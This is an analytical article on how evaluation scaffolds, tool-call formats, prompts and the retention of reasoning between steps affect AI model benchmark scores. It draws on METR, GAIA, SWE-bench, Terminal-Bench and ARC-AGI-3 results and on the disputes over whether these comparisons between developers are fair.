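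It is unclear why the two models differ. METR's researcher thinks Triframe mostly suits reasoning models in general, not OpenAI's in particular. The preliminary results are also what one would expect if the loop still suited OpenAI's models better, but two models are too few to tell whether the difference depends on the developer.

### Whether GPT models do better in Codex

Critics have argued that METR's scaffolds put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post from April 2026, originally claimed that METR never tested models in Claude Code or Codex and had therefore underestimated the best systems since May 2025. It argued that much of the practical progress in AI coding during 2025 came from these scaffolds rather than from better models. The writers added a correction after a reader pointed to METR's results. They had also called METR's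 scaffold "Inspect", which is the framework METR runs its scaffolds in.

The correction doesn't affect their more specific claim about GPT models. The post quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-5.3 as "optimized for agentic coding tasks in Codex or similar environments". The writers believe the same is true of GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, and they report a general consensus that GPT models do better in Codex than elsewhere. They don't give measurements. If they are right, testing GPT-5 in Codex did not fully test the claim, because later models may have had more training for that scaffold.

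The best evidence against them comes from METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes in its own scaffold (95% confidence interval 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) and at less than an hour in Codex. A simple scaffold with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's, though METR had spent much less time refining it. METR suspects that Codex is designed for slightly different ways of working.

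This evidence is only suggestive, because the Codex runs used a different set of tasks for technical reasons. METR considered the sets reasonably comparable and called the findings preliminary. If the comparison is roughly right, the model's horizon in METR's scaffold was more than 2.7 times as long as in Codex. Codex would then be unlikely to have an advantage on METR's tasks, even with a model that OpenAI had tuned for Codex.

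In the comments on the post, a METR researcher confirmed the tests and said that METR had also tried other scaffolds from the research literature. Another commenter found the result surprising, because the choice of scaffold seemed to make a large difference on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench and for the company Cognition.

The mix of tasks may explain part of the contrast. According to the post, METR's current set has 228 tasks, of which 82 take people less than four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of those, and on 94% of tasks that take between 16 minutes and just over an hour. With scores this high, a difference between scaffolds would have to appear mainly on the few longer tasks. METR's failure to find a significant difference is therefore weaker evidence than one would expect from 228 tasks.

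The critics and METR may also be describing different uses of the models. Programmers who prefer GPT models in Codex are judging work that they supervise and correct, while METR measures whether an agent finishes a task alone. Codex could make GPT-5 better at supervised work but no better, or worse, at finishing tasks alone.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Unlike METR's test, Starace's experiment ran every model in every scaffold. It used 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each. They came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps.

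The first scaffold was a ReAct loop. In the second, planner-actor-rater, a planner writes a short list of steps, an actor carries them out with tools and submits an answer, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without tools, and an executor receives the plan in a fresh prompt. Starace first called the second scaffold "triframe-style" but renamed it because its design differs substantially from Triframe's. Triframe's raters compare actions before the scaffold executes them, while Starace's rater checks an answer after the work is done.

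Partway through testing, Anthropic's API began returning an error code that Anthropic's own software library did not recognise, which ended many of the Anthropic models' runs. The error affected 43 of Claude Opus 4.7's 258 attempts at Level 2 in planner-actor-rater and 53 in planner-then-executor, but none in ReAct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at Level 2 excluding the affected attempts, with an additional row for Opus in which they count as failures.

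| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Opus 4.7, affected attempts counted as failures | 55.8 | 69.8 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Without the affected attempts, a different model scores highest in each scaffold: GPT-5.5 in ReAct, Opus in planner-actor-rater and Gemini in planner-then-executor. Moving both models from ReAct to planner-actor-rater takes Opus from 21 points behind GPT-5.5 to 6 points ahead. Opus's score rises by 28 points, the largest effect in the experiment. On the easier questions, the choice of scaffold changes the three flagship models' scores by only 3 to 6 points.

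At Level 2 the strongest Anthropic model gained the most, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds affect all the models equally (*p* < 0.0001), with or without the affected attempts.

Only Anthropic's models clearly did better with planner-actor-rater than with ReAct. At Level 2, Haiku gained 19 points, Sonnet 22 and Opus 28. Gemini gained 6 and GPT-5.5 gained 2, and both of those gains could easily be chance. A more structured loop can still help another developer's model, since Gemini gained 17 points from planner-then-executor.

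The defect makes the size of the effect on Opus uncertain. Counting the affected attempts as failures is too harsh, since the model might have answered some of them correctly. But leaving them out may be too generous, because the error tended to occur after compaction had removed earlier web addresses from the record. That happens in long runs, which probably involve harder questions. If Opus would have failed all 43 affected attempts in planner-actor-rater, its gain over ReAct is 14 points, and if it would have succeeded in all of them, the gain is 31. Opus benefits in either case, but the change in its ranking against GPT-5.5 is uncertain, because GPT-5.5 leads in all three scaffolds if the affected attempts are counted as failures.

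Even then, the change of scaffold probably does affect these two models differently. Moving from ReAct to planner-actor-rater helps Opus about 12 points more than it helps GPT-5.5, and Starace's confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 6 points for that difference. Without the affected attempts, the difference is 26 points, about five standard errors from zero.

A more serious problem is that the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser the model had to operate page by page, while the other two had a text editor and a web search that used each provider's own search service where available. Some of Opus's 28-point gain over its ReAct score may therefore come from better search. The tools may also explain why ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt at Level 2, compared with 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor.

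The two structured scaffolds shared a set of tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of the loop much better. Haiku scored 26 points higher in planner-actor-rater than in planner-then-executor, while Gemini scored 11 points lower. Both differences are statistically significant, and the defect cannot account for Gemini's because it affected only Anthropic's models. For Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.5, the differences between the two loops could be due to chance. The Haiku and Gemini results suggest that a loop can help one developer's model and hurt another's, and they are better evidence of this than the 28-point gap. However, Haiku is a smaller model than Gemini, so the contrast may reflect size more than developer.

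Starace's results seem to contradict METR's footnote. In METR's preliminary measurements, the Anthropic model did better in the simple loop and the OpenAI model in the elaborate one. In Starace's experiment, Anthropic's models gained most from leaving the simple loop and GPT-5.5 gained little. The studies used different models, tasks and tools, and planner-actor-rater is not Triframe, so both could be right. But neither supports a general rule, such as using simple loops for Claude and elaborate ones for GPT.

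Starace also ran all five models with reasoning mode off to save money, although the original plan was to leave it on. This may have affected the models differently. A separate planner could supply some of the deliberation a model would normally do itself, so part of the structured loops' benefit might disappear with reasoning on.

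## Tools and prompts that some models were trained to use

Starace's scaffolds differed in their tools as well as their loops. Tools can favour one model over another even when the loop is the same, because each tool accepts requests in a fixed format. Models trained on that format may have an advantage over a rival's models that were not.

### One edit in two formats

Suppose a file called shop.py contains a function that should return a price after a discount, but returns the discount itself. The line `return price * rate` has to become `return price * (1 - rate)`. Anthropic's text editor tool makes such a change by replacing one piece of text with another, so the model writes:

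```json
{
  "command": "str_replace",
  "path": "shop.py",
  "old_str": "    return price * rate",
  "new_str": "    return price * (1 - rate)"
}
```

OpenAI's apply_patch tool takes a diff, which marks lines to delete with a minus sign and lines to add with a plus sign. This is the same edit, with the diff laid out for reading:

```
type: update_file
path: shop.py
diff:
@@ def discounted(price, rate):
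-    return price * rate
+    return price * (1 - rate)
```

The line beginning with @@ helps to locate the change. A diff can also include unchanged lines, which begin with a space.

Models can make different mistakes with the two formats. According to Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, the old text must match the file exactly, including indentation, and the scaffold should return an error if it matches in several places. If shop.py had the same faulty line in two functions, the first request above would fail until the model quoted more of the surrounding code. A diff can name the right function in its @@ line, but a model breaks the format if it omits the space before an unchanged line. A model used to diffs might also copy a minus sign into the old text for Anthropic's tool, which would then find no match. The model can usually try again, but each failed edit uses tokens.

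A scaffold doesn't have to explain Anthropic's or OpenAI's editing format to models trained on that format. Anthropic built its editor's schema, which defines the fields in a request, into Claude. Programmers who follow OpenAI's *Apply Patch* don't supply a schema either, because OpenAI's models are already trained to write the request. A model from another company needs a description in its prompt, unless its developer also trained it on the same tool.

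### How a model learns a tool's format

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. Those choices include every token of every tool call. A malformed call accomplishes nothing, so the calls in successful runs are mostly well-formed, and the model learns their format as it learns to solve the tasks.

Some developers also train models directly on the tool-call format. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports that the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba checked each tool call against a set of rules during reinforcement learning of a coding model and penalised the tokens of invalid calls.

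Anthropic and OpenAI both tell programmers that this kind of training matters. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with its own tools for editing files, running commands and a few other jobs. Anthropic says Claude calls these tools more reliably than equivalent custom tools, and recovers from errors better when using them.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* strongly recommends the company's exact version of apply_patch because OpenAI trained the model "to excel at this diff format". OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex mainly with a terminal tool and warns that other custom tools take more tuning. It has also seen better results when the model writes a terminal command as one string instead of a list of parts, and it recommends shortening long outputs by cutting the middle, to match what the model is used to. An evaluator who wrote a general-purpose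 scaffold could easily differ from OpenAI on all of these points without knowing that they mattered.

Neither company gives measurements to support this advice. *Codex Models in Third-Party Harnesses* (2026), a blog post, gives a practical example from a coding tool in which GPT-5 models did noticeably worse than users expected. The tool's makers fixed the problem by giving GPT models apply_patch and keeping the standard editing tools for Claude and other models.

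### Does the practice carry over?

Researchers can test the effect of training more directly on open models, because they can control what the models practise on. The Qwen team trained models on runs from one scaffold and tested them in others. More training steadily improved performance in the same scaffold, but the gains did not carry over strongly to others. Training on runs from OpenHands, an open-source coding scaffold, transferred poorly to SWE-agent, another scaffold, while transfer in the opposite direction was moderately successful.

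*Hybrid-Gym* (2026) reports a similar dependence on particular actions. The researchers trained a coding agent on runs in which an agent had to locate functions, and those runs included edits in the string-replacement format. Removing the edits from the training data caused a large drop in the share of 50 easy SWE-bench problems that the agent solved. However, this removed all the practice in editing, so it doesn't show how much worse an agent performs when it has practised editing in one format and has to use another.

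A model can also learn to operate a scaffold without becoming a better programmer. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model tuned on runs in the SWE-agent scaffold, by deleting methods from the web framework Django and asking the model to write them again. The tuned model beat its base model inside the scaffold but not without it. It scored 66.6 without the scaffold and 39.6 with it when it had ten steps, and needed 75 steps to reach 63.5. An evaluator who tested both models only in SWE-agent would have concluded that the tuning had made the model better at coding.

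Other experiments found more transfer. *DCAS* (2026) tuned a small Qwen coding model only on runs in Claude Code, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold. Its score rose from 35.4% to 39.2%. If each of the 500 tasks ran once and the results before and after tuning had the correlation of one half assumed earlier, this gain is about 1.8 standard errors from zero, which suggests transfer but is not conclusive.

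*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) fitted a scaffold to a model instead of training a model to use one. An automated process repeatedly revised the scaffold using GPT-5.4's results on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. Other developers' models gained more from the revised scaffold than GPT-5.4 did at two other reasoning settings, which suggests that the process did more than adapt the scaffold to GPT-5.4. The improvements ranged from 2.3 to 10.1 points, or roughly two to nine tasks, so the differences between models are uncertain. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a scaffold built around one company's model must favour that company.

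A model doesn't always do best in its own developer's scaffold. When the Qwen team ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 25.8% in Alibaba's Qwen Code, but 36.2% in Terminus-2, a general scaffold that uses only the command line. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 41.6% in Claude Code and 51.7% in the same version of Terminus-2. With 89 tasks, each difference is only about two standard errors if every task ran once, but both are in the same direction as METR's results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A familiar tool can help a model while other parts of the same scaffold, such as instructions written for interactive use, lower its score.

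### Training on many formats

A developer can avoid depending on a particular scaffold by training a model on several. The Qwen team generated training runs with six scaffolds, including SWE-agent, OpenHands, Claude Code and Qwen Code. It also varied how the training data described tools and laid out calls, using JSON, XML, Python-style calls and other formats. Using more of these formats raised scores on SWE-bench Verified when the amount of data and the training method were held fixed.

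The team then tested whether models could follow the formats of five coding tools, which the report doesn't name. Each system prompt specified a format, and the score was the percentage of questions on which the model wrote a correctly formatted tool call.

| Model | Lowest of five formats | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.0 | 84.0 | 49.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 100.0 | 85.4 |
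| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.0 | 98.0 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 69.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 48.0 | 93.8 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 83.0 | 98.0 | 92.7 |

GLM-4.7, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, formatted every tool call correctly in one format and none in another. An evaluator who used only the second format would learn almost nothing about its coding ability. But the Qwen team built this test and used feedback from its in-house tests to improve its own model, so Qwen3-Coder-Next had an advantage. The scores also measure only whether calls are formatted correctly. In a real run, a model that makes a formatting error may get an error message and correct itself, and an evaluator who uses the developer's own interface for tool calls may avoid the problem entirely.

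DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, also trains on varied tools and formats. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) tested the finished model in eight configurations of six scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and DeepSeek's own. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, its scores ranged from 65.5% in the open-source scaffold OpenCode to 74.2% in mini-SWE-agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they ranged from 84.1% in Codex to 90.6% in the simplest mode of DeepSeek's scaffold. DeepSeek considers the model's performance robust across scaffolds and credits the variety in its training data.

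The model works in all eight configurations, but a range of almost nine points is large compared with the differences between leading models. In DeepSeek's comparison table, for example, V4.1-Flash leads Claude Opus 5 on DeepSWE by 74.2% to 74.0%. The experiment tested only one model, so it can't show whether changing the scaffold would reverse that order.

### Epoch AI rebuilds its scaffold

In its early runs of SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI gave every model the tools from SWE-agent, which include a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time and an editor that checks for errors. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that some models often could not call these tools and so failed the task. DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 33% in Epoch AI's setup, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless, a scaffold that leads the model through fixed steps. Brand and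 Denain attribute such differences partly to developers optimising their models for some scaffolds more than others.

Epoch AI later found that newer models were still sensitive to the scaffold. Switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on the benchmark by up to 11 points, and changed the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, by up to 15. Epoch AI called the scaffold the biggest single influence on overall performance and found that the choice of scaffold matters most for weaker models.

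We can't tell from these maximum differences how much the gap between the two models changed. Suppose both differences came from the same pair of scaffolds. Switching scaffolds would change the gap by 4 points if both models did better with the same one, and by 26 points if they did better with different ones. A 4-point change would matter only if the models were close, while a 26-point change could reverse a large lead.

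Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a major upgrade released on 12 February 2026. The standard scaffold is now a simple loop with three tools: bash, an Anthropic-style text editor and an OpenAI-style apply_patch. A model can therefore fix shop.py in either of the formats shown above, or with an ordinary terminal command. Epoch AI chose the two editors because they belong to the two leading interfaces for coding models and because other developers often adopt them. They also have public specifications and have changed little over several generations of models. For example, Anthropic released four versions of its editor between October 2024 and July 2025, and the main differences were the removal of an undo command and a new option to limit how much of a file it displays.

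The next day, Epoch AI added Claude Code and Codex, so readers can compare some models in both the standard scaffold and a developer's scaffold. It also gave OpenAI models released after GPT-5.1 new native versions of apply_patch and the shell tool, which OpenAI builds into its own interface. On 6 March it tidied the code that supplies these tools and added guards to stop them from overriding the tools inside Codex. Without these guards, a run labelled "Codex" might not have tested Codex as OpenAI built it. Epoch AI did not expect either update to affect existing scores.

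### Did the order change?

After the February upgrade, Epoch AI re-evaluated key models and found that they performed significantly better. Its changelog doesn't list each model's scores before and after, and the benchmark's default graph leaves out the older results. *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a gu-log blog post, relays two later scores, 68% for GPT-5.1 and 74% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI reports 76.3% for GPT-5.1, so a gap of about 8 points remained after the upgrade. These sources don't show whether the upgrade changed the order of any two models.

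Before-and-after scores would not isolate the effect of the editing tools, because Epoch AI changed the environments and token limits in the same upgrade. A model's score might have risen because it could use an editor it had been trained to use, or because its test environments stopped breaking. To separate these effects, Epoch AI would have to run the new version with and without the two editors.

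### Are two developers' tools neutral towards the others?

Giving every model both editors removes the most obvious unfairness between Anthropic and OpenAI. Its fairness to other developers depends on whether their models were trained on these tools, and many probably were. Qwen's training data includes runs in Claude Code and edits in both search-and-replace and diff formats, and Epoch AI says other developers often adopt the two tools. A model trained on neither can still edit files through bash.

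But having bash available doesn't make the setup equal. Claude and GPT models can choose an editor they know well, while a model trained on a third format has to choose between two unfamiliar editors and the terminal. It may pick badly, or make mistakes that a Claude or GPT model would avoid. The descriptions of the two editors also take up space in its prompt and are of little use to it.

The models don't all receive exactly the same tools, either. OpenAI's newer models get the native versions. According to *Responses API Patches function*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the native apply_patch comes with hidden instructions that include a rule against patching files any other way. If so, those models have guidance about which editor to use that the others lack. Epoch AI's prompt may slightly favor Anthropic's models, because it is close to the one that SWE-bench's developers use for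 their own tests, which resembles Anthropic's prompts for the benchmark.

An evaluator could test whether the two editors favor some models by running each model twice, once with bash alone and once with all three tools. If adding the editors raised Claude's and GPT's scores by 5 points each and Kimi's by 1, Kimi would lose 4 points relative to each of the others. Kimi may just have less need for the editors, so its smaller gain wouldn't prove that the setup had under-elicited it, but it would show that the choice of tools affects the comparison.

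Another option is to give every model a terminal and no separate editing tool. SWE-bench's developers did this in their February 2026 update by running all the models in mini-SWE-agent. Willison (2026) welcomed the results in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* because the AI companies had not reported them themselves. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, takes the same approach with Terminus-2. Almost every coding model has been trained to use a terminal, so this looks like a fair basis for comparison.

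Results from the Qwen team suggest that using one scaffold for every model isn't entirely neutral. The team ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and OpenHands, which have specialised tools, and in mini-SWE-agent, which has only bash. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Model | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
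| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 74.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2 | 70.4 | 70.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.2 | 70.8 | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2 | 67.2 | 72.6 |

Sonnet falls from second place in SWE-agent to sixth in mini-SWE-agent. It leads Qwen3-Coder-Next by 5.4 points in SWE-agent and trails it by 2.7 in mini-SWE-agent, a change of 8.1 points. On the same assumptions as before, with one run per task, that change is about 2.8 standard errors from zero. Qwen's lead in mini-SWE-agent is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so the two scaffolds very probably affect the models differently, but the reversal could be chance. The scaffolds also differ in more than their tools.

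Opus loses only 0.4 points in the same move. Both models come from Anthropic, so a bash-only scaffold can affect two models from the same developer differently, and an evaluator can't estimate a new model's sensitivity to tools from who made it. A model trained for many formats can also be sensitive to the scaffold. Qwen3-Coder-Next's scores stay within a point of each other here, but on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, they range from 56.2% in mini-SWE-agent to 64.3% in OpenHands.

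A third possibility is to give each model the editor it was trained to use, as the makers of the coding tool described earlier did for GPT. The evaluator would have to find out which editor each developer used in training. Anthropic and OpenAI publish that information, so their models would benefit first. A model whose developer publishes less might get a generic editor by default.

SWE-bench Verified now reveals little about how much tools help the leading models. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 in a bash-only setup, and all four solved at least 95% of the tasks that take a person under an hour. Better tools could raise those scores by only a few points. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also warns that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may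 have seen the problems or their solutions in training. A model that remembers a fix depends less on tools to find it, so tools could matter more on newer, harder tasks.

### The wording of the prompt

On simple tests, prompt wording now seems to matter much less than tools. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and temperatures. The model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. The test has 198 questions, so the standard error of one run is about 3 points. Epoch AI found similar variation when it repeated the test without changing anything.

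This result is reassuring about one model on one multiple-choice test. To check whether the effect of a prompt depends on the model, Epoch AI would have needed to try the same prompts on models from other developers. A prompt could leave gpt-oss's score unchanged and still lower another model's by several points, perhaps because it requires an answer format that the other model handles badly.

OpenAI has not always used one prompt for every model. Its public testing library, simple-evals, gave models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 a one-line system prompt describing them as a helpful assistant. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a long system prompt, ChatGPT-based models got another message, and reasoning models got none. The different prompts were presumably meant to bring each model closer to how people use it. A comparison between GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in simple-evals therefore includes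 any effect of their different prompts.

Prompts can also go out of date. *Using GPT-4.1* explains that OpenAI trained the model to follow instructions more literally than earlier models, which were more inclined to guess what the user meant. Old prompts therefore need some changes to get the most out of GPT-4.1. If an evaluator gave GPT-4.1 and an older model the same prompt, written for the older model, the wording would suit the older model better.

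OpenAI advises programmers who adapt a scaffold for GPT-5.3-Codex to remove any request for an upfront plan or progress updates, because such requests can make the model stop before it finishes the task. A standard prompt that asks every agent to announce its plan might help some models stay organised but make this one stop early.

OpenAI's guide may also help explain why GPT-5 ended many of METR's Codex runs with offers to a user who didn't exist. The guide includes a version of the Codex prompt for later models, with an instruction to suggest natural next steps, such as running tests or committing changes. If METR's version contained a similar instruction, GPT-5 was following it. For evaluations, OpenAI recommends changing the prompt to make the model more autonomous, or telling the model that nobody is there to answer. An evaluator who runs Codex unmodified is therefore not using OpenAI's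 recommended setup.

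## Whether a model keeps its earlier reasoning between steps

Before each step of the capture-the-flag exercise, the scaffold sent the model a record of its work so far. That record may leave out the model's reasoning. Many models reason privately before they reply, and some developers don't show this reasoning to customers. A scaffold that stores only the replies can send back the model's past actions, but not the reasoning that led to them.

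### How a scaffold loses the reasoning

In a made-up example, a model plays a puzzle game with no instructions. After 20 moves, it reasons privately that the yellow shape is a key, that button 3 rotates the key, and that a door will open when the key points left, but it replies only "button 3". If the scaffold discards private reasoning, the next prompt contains the earlier screens, the words "button 3" and the new screen, so the model has to work out again what the yellow shape is for. If the scaffold keeps the reasoning, the model still has its theory about the key and only has to check it against the new screen.

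Starting again at every move also uses more tokens. Suppose it takes *r* tokens to work out the game and *a* tokens to choose a move, and the model makes *n* moves. It produces about *r* + *na* tokens if it keeps its reasoning, and about *n*(*r* + *a*) if it doesn't. With *r* = 2,500, *a* = 500 and *n* = 100, the totals are about 52,500 and 300,000 tokens.

An evaluator can discard reasoning without meaning to. OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, became a common format, and Epoch AI notes that other companies offer compatible versions. An evaluator can therefore use the same code to reach almost any model. But a wrapper built around the common format may not support features that only one developer offers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) recommends the company's newer Responses API instead. With GPT-5.6, the scaffold passes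 the ID of the previous response, and OpenAI's server restores the reasoning without the scaffold having to see it.

When a long run fills the context window, a scaffold can summarize earlier messages (compaction), as Codex does, or delete the oldest ones (rolling truncation). Truncation might delete the screens that showed how the key works. A summary could preserve that rule in one line, but it can also lose details, as happened to the web addresses in Starace's GAIA runs.

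### One plain setup for every model

These two choices became the subject of a public dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. The benchmark comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit founded in 2024 by the AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop. The model receives each screen as text, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* accepts one action per reply. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people who were new to the game. To score 100%, a model must complete every level in no more actions than the human baseline, which is the median for the people who completed that level.

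Anyone can play the 25 public games. For official scores, ARC Prize uses a semi-private set, which it sends to AI companies' APIs under agreements that the companies will not keep the data. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, even though ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects lower scores on them. A score on one set therefore can't be converted into a score on the other.

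When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it gave every model the same system prompt and allowed no custom scaffolds on the official leaderboard. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built a scaffold for the task. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-made scaffold and scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

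ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organization rewrote its default prompt around the time it tested Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%. ARC Prize added an invitation for models to carry information forward alongside each action. Scores from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable unless ARC Prize reran the earlier model.

### OpenAI turns on two settings

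GPT-5.6 Sol received its official score of 7.8% in early July 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% on 24 July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that ARC Prize ran the games at only one of the model's reasoning levels because the testing window was short.

OpenAI published its objection five days later. Its researchers had examined Sol's runs and found that the official scaffold discarded all private reasoning after each action. The scaffold kept Sol's past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. It also used rolling truncation, deleting the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, and uses both in ChatGPT and Codex.

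OpenAI then rebuilt the scaffold with its Responses API and turned both settings on. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time reasoning before each move and followed more coherent strategies. By the method used earlier for pass rates, a gain of 25 points on 25 games is two to three standard errors from zero, so chance probably doesn't explain it. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so it is unclear how much each setting contributed.

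This experiment doesn't show that Sol is better than Opus 5 at these games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the first score comes from the public games and the second from the semi-private ones. OpenAI also changed the setup only for its own model, and Opus 5 might have improved with similar changes.

The Decoder reports a further disagreement over whether ARC Prize had accessed OpenAI's models through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already had. If so, the official setup was less equal than it looked, because Claude could have had access to more of its earlier work even though both models would have received the same prompt and games.

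Chollet replied that scaffolds built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were still not allowed. He accepted general API settings if they were available to all customers and the company had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when different companies' models use different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The Decoder interpreted his reply as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

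### GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two scaffolds. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer designed, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

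| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
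| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The best-known comparison, 62.7% with 99.9%, mixes two reasoning settings. The adapter adds 36 points at the max setting and 45 at the high setting. Both effects are far too large to be chance, and the adapter was cheaper at every setting. For games solved with both scaffolds at the same reasoning setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

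An evaluator could also draw opposite conclusions about the value of reasoning from the two scaffolds. Raising reasoning effort from low to max adds 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one in the adapter, because the score there is already 98%.

The top row is harder to explain because, with reasoning set to "none", there should be little or no private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still raises the score by more than 61 points. Compaction, or a fuller record of the conversation, may therefore account for much of the gain at that setting. In the Standard harness, Astra also scores twice as high with no reasoning as with a low amount, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the scaffold can keep. ARC Prize could test these explanations by running Astra with retained reasoning alone and with compaction alone.

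Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different scaffolds, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Even that comparison may not be entirely equal, because ARC Prize's policy limits spending to $10,000 per run and every one of Astra's runs cost more. If the limit cut short any earlier model's run, Astra had more chance to succeed.

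### Does a developer's memory system belong in the test?

The main argument for the adapter is that it runs the model under the conditions it was trained for. OpenAI's models learn to act with their earlier reasoning available, so a scaffold that removes it puts them in a situation that is rare in their training and in OpenAI's products. The settings contain no information about the games, and any programmer who uses the API can turn them on. If the test is meant to measure what customers could get a model to do, leaving out a documented feature understates what the model can do.

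ARC Prize's own principles give this view some support. Its policy is to keep the testing procedure as similar as it can for people and AI systems. A person who works out how a key rotates still remembers it on the next move. Discarding a model's reasoning between moves therefore makes its situation less like a human player's, even though it gives every model the same interface.

The case for the Standard harness is that deciding what to write down is part of the skill being measured, so a model that takes poor notes scores badly for a reason related to its ability. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this minimal interface, which gives the model all the information it needs and a way to keep notes.

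The adapter also makes it harder for outsiders to understand a result. ARC Prize passes Astra's reasoning from one request to the next but can't see it. ARC Prize can check which actions the model took and how many, but not what information it relied on. The notes in the Standard harness are readable, and ARC Prize discovered from them that Astra had devised a compact notation for tracking objects and planning moves.

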